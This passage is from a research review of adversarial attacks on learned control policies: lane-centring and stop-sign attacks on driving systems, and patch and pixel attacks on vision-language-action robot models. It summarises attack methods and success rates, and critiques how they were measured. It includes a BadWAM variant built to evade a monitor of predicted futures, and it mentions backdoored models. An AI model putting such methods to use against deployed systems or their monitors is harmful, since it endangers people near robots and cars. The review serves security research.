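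The theory also limits the harm from attacks that change the agent's behaviour only slightly. Let D be the largest difference between the agent's action probabilities at a true state and at an allowed false one, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The agent's loss is then at most

2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D

where R_max is the size of the largest reward. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter over an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, and the factor in front of R_max · D is about 19,800. The horizon appears squared, as in the T²ε bound of Ross and Bagnell. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no agent can lose more than 200, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 1%.

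The bound still suggests defending the agent by penalizing it during training when a small perturbation changes its action. On the humanoid, this raised the score under the strongest attack tested from 884 to 6,074, and also raised the score without an attack. On a one-legged hopping robot, the defended agent still lost about 60% of its score under attack.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that when policies can use only the current observation, there is not always one that is best from every starting state. Improving the outcome from one state can worsen it from another. In a three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an adversary gets no reward when the adversary makes it mistake one state for another. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward because it ignores the observation.

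*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent with a memory could detect patterns in the false observations and outperform any agent without one. It also presents the first algorithm for finding approximately optimal strategies for both the agent and the attacker.

The 2020 theory assumes that the adversary always responds to a given state in the same way. This covers the threshold rule of Lin and colleagues, which depends only on the current screen. It does not directly cover a patch that disappears at step 50, or an attacker with only ten perturbations left, because those attacks also depend on the time or on the attacker's earlier actions. Zhang and colleagues left such adversaries to future work.

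### When the car's own motion changes the view

Physics limits how much one false image can affect a car. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, with a patch on the road that looks like dirt. OpenPilot's automated lane centring detects the lane lines in a camera image and steers the car between them, and the patch makes the detected lane bend.

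OpenPilot lets the steering wheel turn by at most 1.25° between camera images, so a single image, however wrong, can move the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph. The car has to drift 73.5 cm to leave its lane on a highway, which would take about two minutes if each image added only 0.3 mm.

With the patch, it took less than a second on average. Each false image adds to the steering angle left by the previous one. The angle changes the car's heading, and the heading moves the car sideways, so the drift speeds up. While the steering turns at its maximum rate, the sideways distance grows roughly with the cube of the time. Errors accumulate here even if the lane detector works as well at the edge of the lane as in the centre.

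The car's movement also changes how the patch looks. If the first false image makes the car steer right, the next image shows the road from further to the right, and a patch designed for the original view may no longer work. To account for this, Sato and colleagues started from a recording of an ordinary drive along the road. For each image, a simple motion model used the car's previous position and steering decision to compute where the attack would have taken it. They converted the image to a view from above, shifted and rotated it to match the new position, and converted it back to the driver's view. The lane-centring system made a steering decision from this image, and the motion model used that decision to compute the next position. The motion model plays the role of f in the closed-loop equations.

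Optimizing the patch to account for the car's movement worked better than optimizing it for a single image with random shifts in viewpoint. With a 12-metre patch, the first method succeeded in 66% of scenarios and the second in none. With a 36-metre patch, the rates were 100% and 50%. In the main tests, which used 80 scenarios from real driving recordings, the attack took the car out of its lane at least 97.5% of the time. An attack counted as successful only if it worked within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver needs to react to a hazard.

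Those tests used the same kind of motion model that the researchers had used to design the attack. In a more independent check with a separate driving simulator, the car crashed from all 18 starting positions. In many of those runs, the car started off-centre, and the system first steered it back toward the middle of the lane, then off the road once the patch took effect.

Sato and colleagues also tested a real car, with no patch on the road, by feeding the lane detector's false outputs from the simulation directly into the car's software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. In a separate small-scale experiment, a real camera filmed a printed patch on a model road, and the system's steering angle was close to the intended one. The camera stayed still, so neither experiment tested the complete loop of printed patch,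 camera and moving car.

### From a missed stop sign to a missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues got a very different result for stop signs in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They tested published attacks that put a patch on a sign so that a car's object detector misses it. They filmed printed signs from the road at distances between 45 and 4 metres and measured how often each detector missed them. They then simulated a complete driving system and randomly dropped detections at the rate measured for each distance.

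The five attacks hid the stop sign in about 45% of images on average, and the best one hid it in 71%. None of them made the car run the sign in any trial at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

Whether the car brakes depends on when the detector misses the sign and how the car uses its detections. A tracker links detections over time. In Apollo, an industrial driving system, it registers an object after 4 consecutive detections and drops it after 6 consecutive misses. If an attack hides the sign in 70% of images, independently each time, the chance that it hides the sign in six given consecutive images is only about 12%. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. One attack with an average success rate of 53% still let the detector find the sign in 90% of images taken 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracker still had the sign when the car needed to begin braking.

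The simulation treated misses at a given distance as independent. Real misses probably come in longer runs because consecutive images look alike. A tracker on the road might therefore lose the sign more often than in this experiment.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which missing the stop sign affects whether the car stops. The average rate of stop-sign violations rose from zero to about 70%. For one detector, the share of images in which it missed the sign rose only from 41% to 62%, but at 35 mph the car went from never running the sign to running it every time.

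The results also depended on how hard the car braked. One original attack at 35 mph caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and gentle braking, but in none with hard braking. A car that brakes gently has to start about 36 metres from the sign, where that attack hid the sign almost all the time. A car that brakes hard can start as late as about 20 metres away, and by then the detector was finding the sign again.

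The zero-violation result was also specific to stop signs. When the same researchers tested an existing attack that hides a pedestrian from the detector, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, and redesigning the attack raised this to about 82%. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) contrasts the stop-sign study with the lane-centring attack and concludes that researchers need closed-loop tests on real hardware.

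### Signs that a car remembers

A tracker typically drops an unseen object within about three seconds. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at a security conference in 2025) found that some commercial cars keep signs in memory much longer. The researchers showed a sign to four recent car models for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove each car past the spot where it had been. Three of the four still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and dropped it only when they passed its position.

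This memory hinders an attacker who wants to hide a real sign. If the system detects the sign once, hiding it afterwards doesn't help, so the attack has to work at every moment when the system could register the sign. But the same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because a single success is enough. Suppose that the sign is visible for m periods, each long enough for the system to register it, and that an attack succeeds in each period with probability x, independently. Then

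- an attack that hides a sign succeeds with probability x^m
- an attack that creates a fake sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these success rates are 3% and 97%. A more detailed version of this calculation gives an estimated success rate of 6.6% for a real attack that hid stop signs in 56.8% of images. Another method could hide signs or create fake ones. It was better at hiding signs in individual images, but its estimated success rates with the memory included were 45% for hiding and 88% for faking.

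A fake sign that the car detects for only a second or so could also affect what the car displays a minute later, because later images without the sign do not clear the detection.

When Wang and colleagues tested printed hiding attacks on the four cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack failed every time. The other two succeeded in all three attempts. Wang's team suggests that the memory may be a major reason for the failures, but both successes were against a car that remembered stop signs, and the one car without the memory recognized the stop sign in every attack. The attacks may have failed mostly because the team designed them on public detectors, not on the unknown ones inside the cars.

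The researchers also ran the tests at 5 mph for safety. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so the systems had far more chances to detect it than they would on a normal road. The researchers judged success by whether the dashboard displayed the sign, not by how the car moved.

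## Attacks that last the whole episode on robot-arm policies, 2024 to 2026

The camera that watches a robot arm usually stays in one place for a whole task, so a patch on the table can affect every image of an episode. Most published attacks on VLA models perturb every frame in this way. The papers report how much an attack can lower the success rate, and a few also give some evidence of how the arm's movements go wrong during the episode.

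### Patches aimed at the arm's movement

OpenVLA chooses each movement component of an action from 256 possible values, as a classifier chooses a label. Choosing the value next to the correct one would be an error for a classifier, but it would barely change the arm's movement. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, therefore designed patches that target the size and direction of the movement. One patch pushes chosen components as far as possible from their correct values. Another steers the gripper away from its intended direction, and a third holds chosen components at zero.

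Researchers put a patch at a fixed place in every image, where it did not cover the robot or the objects, and ran 500 episodes in each of four LIBERO suites. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of episodes without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. With the most harmful adversarial patches, it failed every episode.

The effect of the patches that hold one action component at zero depends on the component. Blocking movement along any one of the three axes made the robot fail at least 99% of the time. Blocking rotation about one of the axes made it fail 67.6% of the time, and only 37.4% in the Object suite, probably because many tasks don't need that rotation. So the robot can sometimes finish a task even when a patch corrupts every action of the episode.

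Wang and colleagues also measured the action error on recorded demonstrations, as a percentage of the largest possible error. For the three position components, an ordinary classifier attack, which only pushes predictions away from the correct value, caused an error of 11.4% and a failure rate of 99.5%. The patch that turns the gripper's path caused a larger error (14.5%) but a lower failure rate (89.7%).

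The evidence about trajectories consists of plots of the gripper's path. The ordinary attack bent the path slightly, and the patch that maximizes the error bent it much more. The patch that turns the gripper's direction made the arm move chaotically, and the gripper sometimes left the camera's view. Wang and colleagues write that an error in one component tends to grow over time, but they did not measure the gap between the attacked and clean paths at successive steps. A constant error at every step would also make the paths diverge, so the plots are not evidence of compounding error.

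On a real arm, a printed patch succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials across three tasks.

### What the failure rates include

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the same patch attacks and several others in a single test framework. On OpenVLA, the patches succeeded in 94% to 100% of episodes, while a standard pixel attack, which makes small changes across the whole image, succeeded in 17%. Pixel attacks are a common way to fool image classifiers, so this looks like evidence that an attack's strength on single images does not carry over to whole episodes.

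However, the researchers scored the two kinds of attack differently. A patch succeeded whenever the robot failed its task. The pixel attack succeeded only if the arm stayed still for the whole trial, so making the arm sweep everything off the table would have counted as unsuccessful. Another whole-image attack, designed to freeze the arm, scored 95% under the same rule. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the pixel attack stopped the robot from finishing its task.

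The patch scores also include failures that would have happened without the patch. The VLA model π0-fast failed about 25% of the time on average under the only patch attack that could be applied to it. The framework covers backdoor attacks too, which train a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. Without the trigger, the backdoored copies of π0-fast failed 22% to 25% of the time, so the patch may have had almost no effect on this model.

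The real-arm result is similarly unclear. π0-fast failed in 42.5% of trials with a printed patch, while backdoored versions of it failed in 40% of trials without their trigger. The comparison is rough because the backdoor training may have made those versions worse than the original. *AttackVLA* presents the 42.5% as evidence that the patch works on real robots, but it isn't strong evidence without a failure rate for the original model without the patch.

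### Easy tasks and precise tasks

Tasks also differ in how much error they tolerate. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five kinds of cloned policy on three simulated tasks in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*. The arm raises a cube above a set height in Lift, moves a drink can from one bin to another in Can, and fits a square nut over a rod in Square. The attack added the same perturbation to every image, bounded at about 6% of the brightness range.

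One of the policies was a diffusion policy, which generates a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Its success rates were:

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Perturbation computed for this policy | Perturbation computed for a separately trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100% | 100% | 47% | 97% |
| Can | 97% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Square | 96% | 96% | 1% | 12% |

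Random noise with the same bound as the attack did no harm, so the failures came from the pattern of the perturbation. When Kalra and colleagues computed the perturbation on one copy of the policy and tested it on another, it made the second copy fail completely on the Can task but hardly affected it on the Lift task.

Kalra and colleagues suggest that Lift leaves more room for error. This fits the earlier gripper example, in which a wider tolerance would turn some misses into successes. But they did not measure each task's tolerance, and the tasks also differ in length and in how many things have to go right. Even on Lift, a simple cloned policy fell from 97% to 7%, and one with a recurrent memory fell from 95% to zero.

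The attack's effect on the diffusion policy also varied widely between runs. The standard deviation around the 47% average was 34 percentage points across three random seeds.

### Plausible at first, then off course

Unlike a fixed perturbation, the attack in *BadWAM* by Li and colleagues can respond to what the robot does, because it computes a new perturbation at every query. It tries small changes to the current image, compares the action chunks that the policy returns, and keeps the change that moves the chunk furthest from the one returned for the clean image. The attacker needs to see only the policy's outputs, not its weights. Like the planning attack on Atari agents, this attack runs in a closed loop.

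The attack targeted world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as which actions to take. Perturbations were limited to about 8 brightness levels out of 255. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, success fell from 96.5% to 43.1% for a model that outputs only actions, from 98.1% to 61.5% for one that predicts future images and actions together, and from 98.4% to 66.1% for one that predicts the future first and then derives its actions. The effect was smaller on RoboTwin, another simulated benchmark, where the three models lost between 7 and 18 percentage points.

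Random noise of the same size also causes part of this loss. With noise alone, the two models that predict the future succeeded in 71.0% and 75.2% of LIBERO episodes. Noise accounts for nearly three quarters of their losses, and searching for a harmful perturbation lowered success by about 9 more points in each case. A stronger attacker with access to the model's internals computed one perturbation at the start of each episode, which lowered success to 49.2% and 52.8%. An attack can evidently be strong without recomputing the perturbation at every query.

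The search was also slow. For one of the models, trying 32 perturbations took about 29 seconds per query, with the simulator paused. For the same attack to work on a real robot, the robot would have to stand still between action chunks.

A second version of the attack was designed to keep the model's predicted future close to the clean prediction, which could hide it from a monitor that checks those predictions. It was nearly as harmful, with success rates of 63.0% and 67.0%. But in a comparison at similar strength, it reduced the change in the predicted future by only 7%, so it is unclear how much harder it would be to detect.

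Li and colleagues describe the failures as gradual, as in the episode where the arm drifted and knocked over nearby objects. As broader evidence, they added up the action deviation at every query and found a larger total in failed episodes. The deviations continued throughout the episode.

The larger total could partly reflect longer episodes. A successful episode ends when the task is complete, whereas a failed one usually continues until it runs out of steps. If each query shifts the actions by 1 unit and the robot queries the policy every 10 steps, an episode that succeeds at step 300 accumulates 30 units and one that fails at step 500 accumulates 50, although the attack was equally strong in both. Li and colleagues do not report adjusting for this. A fairer test would compare totals after the same number of queries, among episodes still running at that point.

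They also report larger action shifts in failed episodes, without describing them as cumulative. If those are averages per query, episode length does not explain the difference. It would still be unclear whether the larger shifts came before the drift or partly resulted from it, because the policy may become easier to mislead once the arm is in an unfamiliar position.

Neither measure is the distance between the robot and where it would have been without the attack. A steady action deviation produces a steadily rising total even if the robot corrects most of its position errors. The study's best evidence for drift is therefore the recorded episode, which shows that drift can happen but not how often.

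### A patch designed from the first few frames

Computing a patch usually requires recordings of complete episodes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different team from the 2024 one, studied how much damage a patch can do if the attacker sees only the beginning of an episode (*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*). The robot runs normally for the first 10 to 40 frames. The attacker designs a patch from those frames alone and leaves it in view, unchanged, until the episode ends.

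The patch has two aims. One is to shift the model's attention away from the objects in the instruction, such as the bowl it has to pick up. The other is to make the gripper's path bend sharply. For a path r(t), the curvature is

κ(t) = ‖r′(t) × r″(t)‖ / ‖r′(t)‖³

which is zero on a straight line and 1/R on a circle of radius R. The method considers many directions in which the gripper could continue from its last recorded position. It chooses the one that would increase the maximum curvature most, and the patch is meant to push the predicted movements that way. The idea is that robots normally move smoothly, so a sharp bend is a sign of disruption. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that curvature is a stand-in for irregular movement and not a direct measure of failure.

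These are the failure rates for OpenVLA with the patch:

| LIBERO suite | Step limit | 10 frames seen | 20 frames | 30 frames | 40 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 33.4% | 70.4% | 73.8% | 72.4% |
| Object | 280 | 83.2% | 86.4% | 90.7% | 89.7% |
| Goal | 300 | 47.0% | 60.2% | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| Long | 520 | 71.0% | 73.8% | 86.6% | 89.1% |

Most of the gain comes by frame 30. In the three shorter suites, the attack weakens slightly from 30 to 40 frames. The team's explanation is that seeing more frames helps the attacker design a better patch but leaves fewer steps in which the patch can act. They also think Spatial is hard to disrupt because its short, constrained movements let the robot correct small errors before it finishes.

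These rates also include the robot's ordinary failures, which are hard to subtract. In the 2024 study, OpenVLA failed 46.3% of Long episodes without a patch. Yet in the 2026 study, the robot failed 12.0% of episodes on the same suite with one of the older patches, redesigned from only 10 frames. A patch is unlikely to improve the robot that much, so the two studies probably used different conditions, or one of the numbers is wrong.

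A second score also counts delay. A failed episode scores 1. A successful episode scores the fraction of the spare steps that the attack used up, where the spare steps are those between the robot's normal finishing time and the step limit. On Spatial with 10 frames, this score averaged 67.6%, compared with a plain failure rate of 33.4%. The robot still finished two thirds of the episodes, but in these the attack used up about half of the spare steps on average, a delay that the failure rate does not measure.

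Wang and colleagues also measured the change of direction at the first frame with the patch. In the Long suite, it was mostly between 30° and 60°. The robot was still in its normal position, so this measures immediate action deviation, not accumulated drift. A turn of this size doesn't by itself make the task fail. If the gripper always moved at 45° to the direct line toward its target, adjusting its heading as it went, it would still arrive after a path about 41% longer. At 60°, the path would be twice as long.

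With the new patch, the arm briefly tried to recover and then veered off course again, overshooting and taking detours, and in the Long suite it often ran out of time. With one of the older patches, the robot typically recovered from its deviations, even though that patch also stayed in view. These descriptions come from example episodes, but the team also tested the effect of removing each of the patch's aims in turn. Without the aim of bending the path, the failure rate with 30 frames was 10 to 19 points lower, depending on the suite. With 10 frames, removing that aim made no difference on Spatial, perhaps because there was too little recorded movement.

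The team then printed an 18 cm patch and stood it facing a real arm's camera. Success at moving a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a toy tiger between bowls fell from 58% to 8%, with 50 trials per condition. They compared the patch with an empty workspace, not a harmless print of the same size, so some of the loss could come from the unfamiliar object in the scene.

### Attacks on the way a model generates actions

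In *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked π0.5, a VLA model that works somewhat like a diffusion policy. At each query, π0.5 starts from random numbers and turns them into an action chunk through a series of small corrections, each of which depends on the image. The "trajectory" in the title is this series of corrections, not the path of the arm, and the attack does not optimize through the episode.

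The attack computes a new perturbation at every query to shift the next five actions, which the robot will carry out before the next query. Pan and colleagues compared a version that targets only those actions with one that also disturbs each internal correction. They did most of their testing on a single LIBERO task, which the robot completed nearly every time without an attack.

With changes of at most 3 brightness levels out of 255, both versions of the attack lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points, while random noise had no effect. So, at least on this task, small pixel changes can be about as reliable as a visible patch at stopping a robot from finishing. With changes of at most 1 level, the version that also targets the internal corrections lowered success by 38 points and the simpler version by 17. The first version's advantage was less consistent on two other tasks, where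 neither version had much effect at 1 level.

An attack optimized over the whole episode would have to predict how each wrong action changes the next image, as the motion model of Sato and colleagues did for cars. Neither Pan's attack nor BadWAM does this. Both maximize the immediate change in the actions, an approach that barely harmed the simulated walker of Zhang, Chen and colleagues. It may do more harm to robot arms, because grasping leaves little room for error, but nobody has directly compared its effects on arms and walkers.

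A patch can also make the robot fail almost at once, without gradual drift. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked π0.5 and its predecessor π0 with a small patch over the gripper, in view of the wrist camera. In simulation, the patch made π0 fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do and π0.5 fail 99.3%. Random patches made them fail 3.7% and 6.5%, respectively.

In each of the five episodes Tae and Lee traced in detail, the decisive mistake came in the first fraction of a second, when the gripper closed too early. It closed within seven steps, after about four on average, compared with about 46 without the patch. The arm then travelled about 40 cm with its gripper shut, and its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 cm.

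They also found a sharp threshold in how far the patch's pixels had to differ from a starting image. The patch broke at most 8.2% of tasks when the difference was limited to 5% of the brightness range, and 97% when the limit was 10%. They attribute this jump to errors that grow inside the model as it generates an action. The task's tolerance for error could produce a similar jump, as it did in the gripper example, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

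### Continuing interference or lasting damage

All of these attacks ran until the episode ended. Wu and colleagues point out that the failure rates therefore mix the patch's effect on the current action with the lasting effects of earlier actions.

Two patches could each make 90% of episodes fail, but in different ways. One might make the arm hover over the wrong bowl for as long as the patch is visible. Removing that patch after five seconds would let the arm go straight to the right bowl and finish the task, if it had enough steps left. The other might make the arm knock the right bowl off the table in the first second and then behave normally, so removing the patch after five seconds would not help.

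Tae and Lee's closed gripper could belong to either case. Nothing has broken and no object has moved, so the robot might open its gripper and start again once the images are clean. But demonstrators probably never closed the gripper in mid-air, so the policy may not have learned to continue from that state. The overturned objects in BadWAM are more clearly lasting damage, although the ongoing attack could also have caused some of the robot's later trouble in that episode.

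Measures of the path have the same limitation. A growing distance from the clean path could mean that the policy cannot recover from its current position, or that it could recover easily but the patch keeps pushing it away. As in the λ example, a steady push can hold a robot off target even if the robot would close the gap once the push stopped. The 2026 finding that robots usually recovered from a weaker patch may understate how well they can correct their position, because the patch was still affecting their actions as they recovered. They might have recovered faster without it.

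Detecting an adversarial patch is enough to protect a robot only if the robot can still finish its task once the patch is covered. A defender cannot tell from a 99% failure rate under a permanent patch whether the robot would recover if a filter covered the patch after one second, or after ten. To find out, an experimenter has to remove the patch partway through the task and let the robot continue from wherever the attack has left it.

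## Attacks on only some frames of an episode, 2025 and 2026

An attack can stop partway through an episode without anyone removing the patch. The camera may turn away from it, an object may cover it, or an attacker who alters the image stream may choose to alter only some frames. In the loop equations, this takes one more symbol, m_t, which is 1 on attacked frames and 0 on clean ones:

õ_t = R(s̃_t) ⊕ m_t·δ

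The sequence of ones and zeros is the exposure pattern. An attacker who controls the image stream can fix it in advance, for example by attacking every third frame. With a physical patch and a moving camera, m_t depends on the state s̃_t, so the robot's movements affect how long the attack lasts.

### What a moving camera sees

Unlike a fixed camera, a camera on the robot's wrist sees a patch on the table only from some positions. Suppose the camera points straight down and has a 60° field of view. At a height of 40 cm, it sees a circle of the table with a radius of 23 cm. As the gripper descends onto a mug, this circle shrinks, and a small patch 15 cm from the mug drops out of view at a height of 26 cm. The robot then completes the grasp using clean images.

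An attack changes this timing by moving the arm. If the patch pulls the gripper 10 cm closer, the patch stays in view down to a camera height of about 9 cm. If it pushes the gripper 10 cm away, the patch leaves the view at once, because the camera would have to be at least 43 cm up to see it from 25 cm away.

A patch on the gripper avoids this problem because it moves with the wrist camera. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) uses two patch placements, one of which is on the robot's gripper or arm. Tae and Lee simulated a gripper patch by pasting it over the same spot in the wrist image before every query, so m_t was always 1. The patch was equivalent to a sticker 2 to 3 cm wide and covered about 2% of the image. Pasting also kept the patch's size, angle and lighting constant, whereas they would be only roughly constant with a real sticker.

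Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, put a 25 cm square patch on the table under an object that the robot had to handle. For every frame, they computed how the patch would look from a fixed camera and from the wrist camera, and kept the original pixels wherever the gripper or an object was in front of it. The patch was in the scene for the whole episode, but the visible part differed between the two cameras and changed over time.

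FastWAM, the model used to design the adversarial patches, completed 95.5% of LIBERO episodes without a patch, 62.3% with a patch of random pixels and 32.5% with the more harmful of the two adversarial patches. LaWAM, which was not used in the design, completed 99%, 92.3% and about 37%. In the Spatial suite, however, FastWAM completed 55% of episodes with the random patch and 49% and 58% with the adversarial ones, so most of the loss there came from having a large, strange square on the table.

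Patches under task objects did more harm than patches elsewhere on the table. Longer exposure could explain this, since the wrist camera has to approach the object and so also approaches the patch. But a patch under the mug also changes the background against which the policy has to find the mug. The success rates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### An attack that keeps itself in view

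In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied the wrist-camera problem. Their simulated gripper had to reach a soup can while a mustard bottle with an adversarial texture stood nearby. They ran 500 episodes of 60 steps in each condition, all from starting positions where the policy could succeed without the attack.

They first compared the textured bottle with a flat patch optimized in the same way. When the camera pointed almost straight down at the patch, the gripper was drawn to the patch in 73% of episodes and to the bottle in 78%. At viewing angles of 70° to 90°, the rates were 11% for the patch and 34% for the bottle. A flat surface seen at 80° fills about 17% of the image area it fills face-on, whereas the side of a bottle remains visible.

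They then compared two versions of the texture, one meant to change the policy's actions as much as possible in any direction and one meant to steer the gripper toward the bottle. The first made the robot miss the can in 15.2% of episodes, and the second in 81.8%. Lee and colleagues explain that the undirected version disrupted the robot only intermittently, and the policy recovered once the bottle left the camera's view. The steering version kept the bottle in view, so each wrong movement helped produce the next.

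This explanation is plausible, but the undirected texture may also have been weaker. The average error in the position part of the action was 0.04 with it and 0.45 with the steering version. An episode's average could be low because the bottle was out of view in most frames, or because the texture barely affected the policy even when the bottle was in view. Comparing errors only on frames that contain the bottle would help distinguish these two possibilities.

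The undirected version also worked best when the gripper started furthest away, at 69 to 80 cm. It caused failures in 34.4% of those episodes and in 8% to 15% of the others, even though its average action error was smallest at that distance. A longer approach leaves fewer of the 60 steps to spare, so a small detour may have been enough to use them up.

The steering attack also worked on a real robot with a wrist camera. In four combinations of scene and object, with 30 trials each, it drew the gripper to the adversarial object in 50% to 73% of trials. It still worked, though less often, without an unbroken view of the object. When the researchers moved the object during the task, the rate was 47% in one scene and 40% in the other. When they hid 40% to 70% of it behind other things, the rates were 43% and 37%.

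### Every second frame, every third, or a chosen few

An attacker who can alter the image stream directly doesn't depend on what the camera can see, but each altered frame takes computation and increases the chance of detection. In *ANNIE*, Huang and colleagues asked how many frames an attacker needs to alter to make a robot unsafe. They attacked two policies, ACT and Baku, that had learned tasks such as cutting an apple, putting a cup on a plate and pouring wine.

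An extra model, trained on about 240 demonstrations per task, predicted from the current images which way to push the robot's next movement and how hard. The attack then computed a small image change that produced roughly that movement. The model had to keep updating the direction because the arm moved. In one test, random pushes caused a safety violation in 10% of attempts, pushes in a fixed direction toward the person in 30%, and pushes in the model's updated directions in 50%.

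Huang and colleagues sorted the violations into three levels. Critical ones bring a dangerous tool too close to a person, dangerous ones involve moving too fast or dropping something near a person, and risky ones are collisions with objects the robot should not touch. They tested nine scenarios with 20 sequences each. The following figures for attacks on every frame are averages and medians calculated from their results for each scenario:

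| | Baku | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Critical violations | 83% | 60% |
| Dangerous violations | 60% | 43% |
| Risky violations | 53% | 47% |
| Median action consistency | 1.48 | 0.02 |
| Median deviation score | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The paper's summary gives averages of 52%, 67% and 50% for the three levels across both policies, but the averages calculated from its detailed results are 72%, 52% and 50%. The paper also does not report how often the policies broke the same safety rules without an attack, so the attack may not have caused all of these violations.

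Action consistency is the angle between consecutive actions, apparently in degrees, and a smaller value means smoother movement. Baku moved much less smoothly than ACT under attack. It is unclear how much of this roughness the attack caused without a value for the unattacked policies.

Huang and colleagues call their other measure action deviation, but it isn't the per-frame difference that Wu and colleagues compute. It measures how unusual the attacked action is compared with the actions in the dataset, divides this by the same measure for the clean action, and subtracts 1. A score of zero means that the two actions are equally unusual, not that they are the same. If the average action is close to zero, a movement of the same size in the opposite direction would also score about zero. (The published formula adds up the ratios over all steps, which would give a large number even for identical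 actions, so the reported scores are presumably averages.)

With this caveat, the ACT results suggest that an attack can do harm without dramatic movement. When ACT had to put a sponge in the sink, the attack caused a violation in every sequence, with a consistency of 0.03 and a deviation score of 0.01. Small pushes in the same direction could add up to a collision, as in the λ example, and a monitor for sudden movements would probably miss them. Huang and colleagues attribute ACT's smoothness to the way it rescales its actions, but they did not test this by giving Baku the same rescaling.

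The comparison of exposure patterns covered only Baku in one scenario. Attacking every frame caused a violation in every sequence, with a deviation score of 4.7. Attacking every second or every third frame lowered the score and the number of violations. The fourth pattern, which was adaptive, attacked often while the extra model specified strong pushes, mostly early in the task, and skipped more frames toward the end. It attacked one frame in 3.05 on average and also caused a violation in every sequence.

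The adaptive pattern attacked about as many frames as the every-third pattern, so its advantage came from when it attacked. This fits the results of the 2017 timing attacks on Atari agents. The evidence is thin, though. With 20 sequences, a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 86%. The deviation score was also 27% higher for attacks on every third frame than for attacks on every second frame, which is odd for a weaker attack and suggests that the measure is noisy. No pattern attacked the same number of frames late in the task, so the comparison does not show that early frames matter most.

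For the robot experiment, the researchers trained ACT on real data for the apple-cutting task, attacked every frame of recorded sequences and replayed the resulting actions on a real arm. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned the knife toward a nearby person and approached them. The camera images came from the recordings, so they did not change when the arm went off course. With live images, the policy might have corrected the movement, or the attack might have pushed the arm further off course.

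### Half an episode, or every nth frame

*ARB4WM* compares more patterns of attacked frames, on agents that have a memory. The four agents, Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro, each keep an internal state that summarises what they have seen and done. They update it with every new image and use it to choose actions. The paper tests the patterns on four simulated control tasks from a suite that includes balancing a pole and walking. The attacker knew everything about the agent and computed a new small change to the whole image for every attacked frame.

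The score combines runs with different perturbation bounds. If R(ε) is the agent's total reward under bound ε, out of a maximum of 1,000, then

score = [R(0)/2 + R(0.04) + R(0.08) + R(0.12)/2] / 3,000

A higher score means a more robust agent. The run without an attack, R(0), has a sixth of the total weight, so a good agent would still score about 0.16 even if an attack reduced its reward to zero at every other bound.

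The table shows Dreamer's results under one of the five attacks, which makes the agent's interpretation of the current image disagree with what its own model of the world had predicted. The last two columns, calculated from the scores, give the loss under each pattern as a percentage of the loss when every frame is attacked. The published table has no score without an attack for these four tasks, so the calculation uses two reference values. The first is 1, the highest possible score. The second is 0.966, Dreamer's score when random noise replaced the attack on every fourth or every sixth frame, which is probably close to its clean score.

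| Frames attacked | Share of frames | Dreamer's score | Loss, if clean score is 1 | Loss, if clean score is 0.966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.585 | 100% | 100% |
| First half | 50% | 0.748 | 61% | 57% |
| Second half | 50% | 0.802 | 48% | 43% |
| Every 2nd | 50% | 0.803 | 47% | 43% |
| Every 4th | 25% | 0.950 | 12% | 4% |
| Every 6th | 17% | 0.963 | 9% | 1% |

Attacking every second frame causes nearly half the loss of attacking every frame, roughly in proportion to the number of frames attacked. Attacking every fourth frame causes only 4% to 12% of the full loss, far less than a quarter. The other three agents behave similarly, with attacks on every fourth frame causing 10% to 15% of their full loss, given a clean score of 1.

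The attack in the table was one of the milder ones, reducing R2-Dreamer's score to 0.607 when it altered every frame. An attack that makes the agent underestimate its future reward reduced the score to 0.442. When this stronger attack altered only every fourth frame, the score was 0.890, so the loss was about 20% of the loss from altering every frame, assuming a clean score of 1. For Dreamer-InfoNCE, it was 19%. Both are below the 25% that a proportional loss would give, but the gap is much smaller than for the attack in the table.

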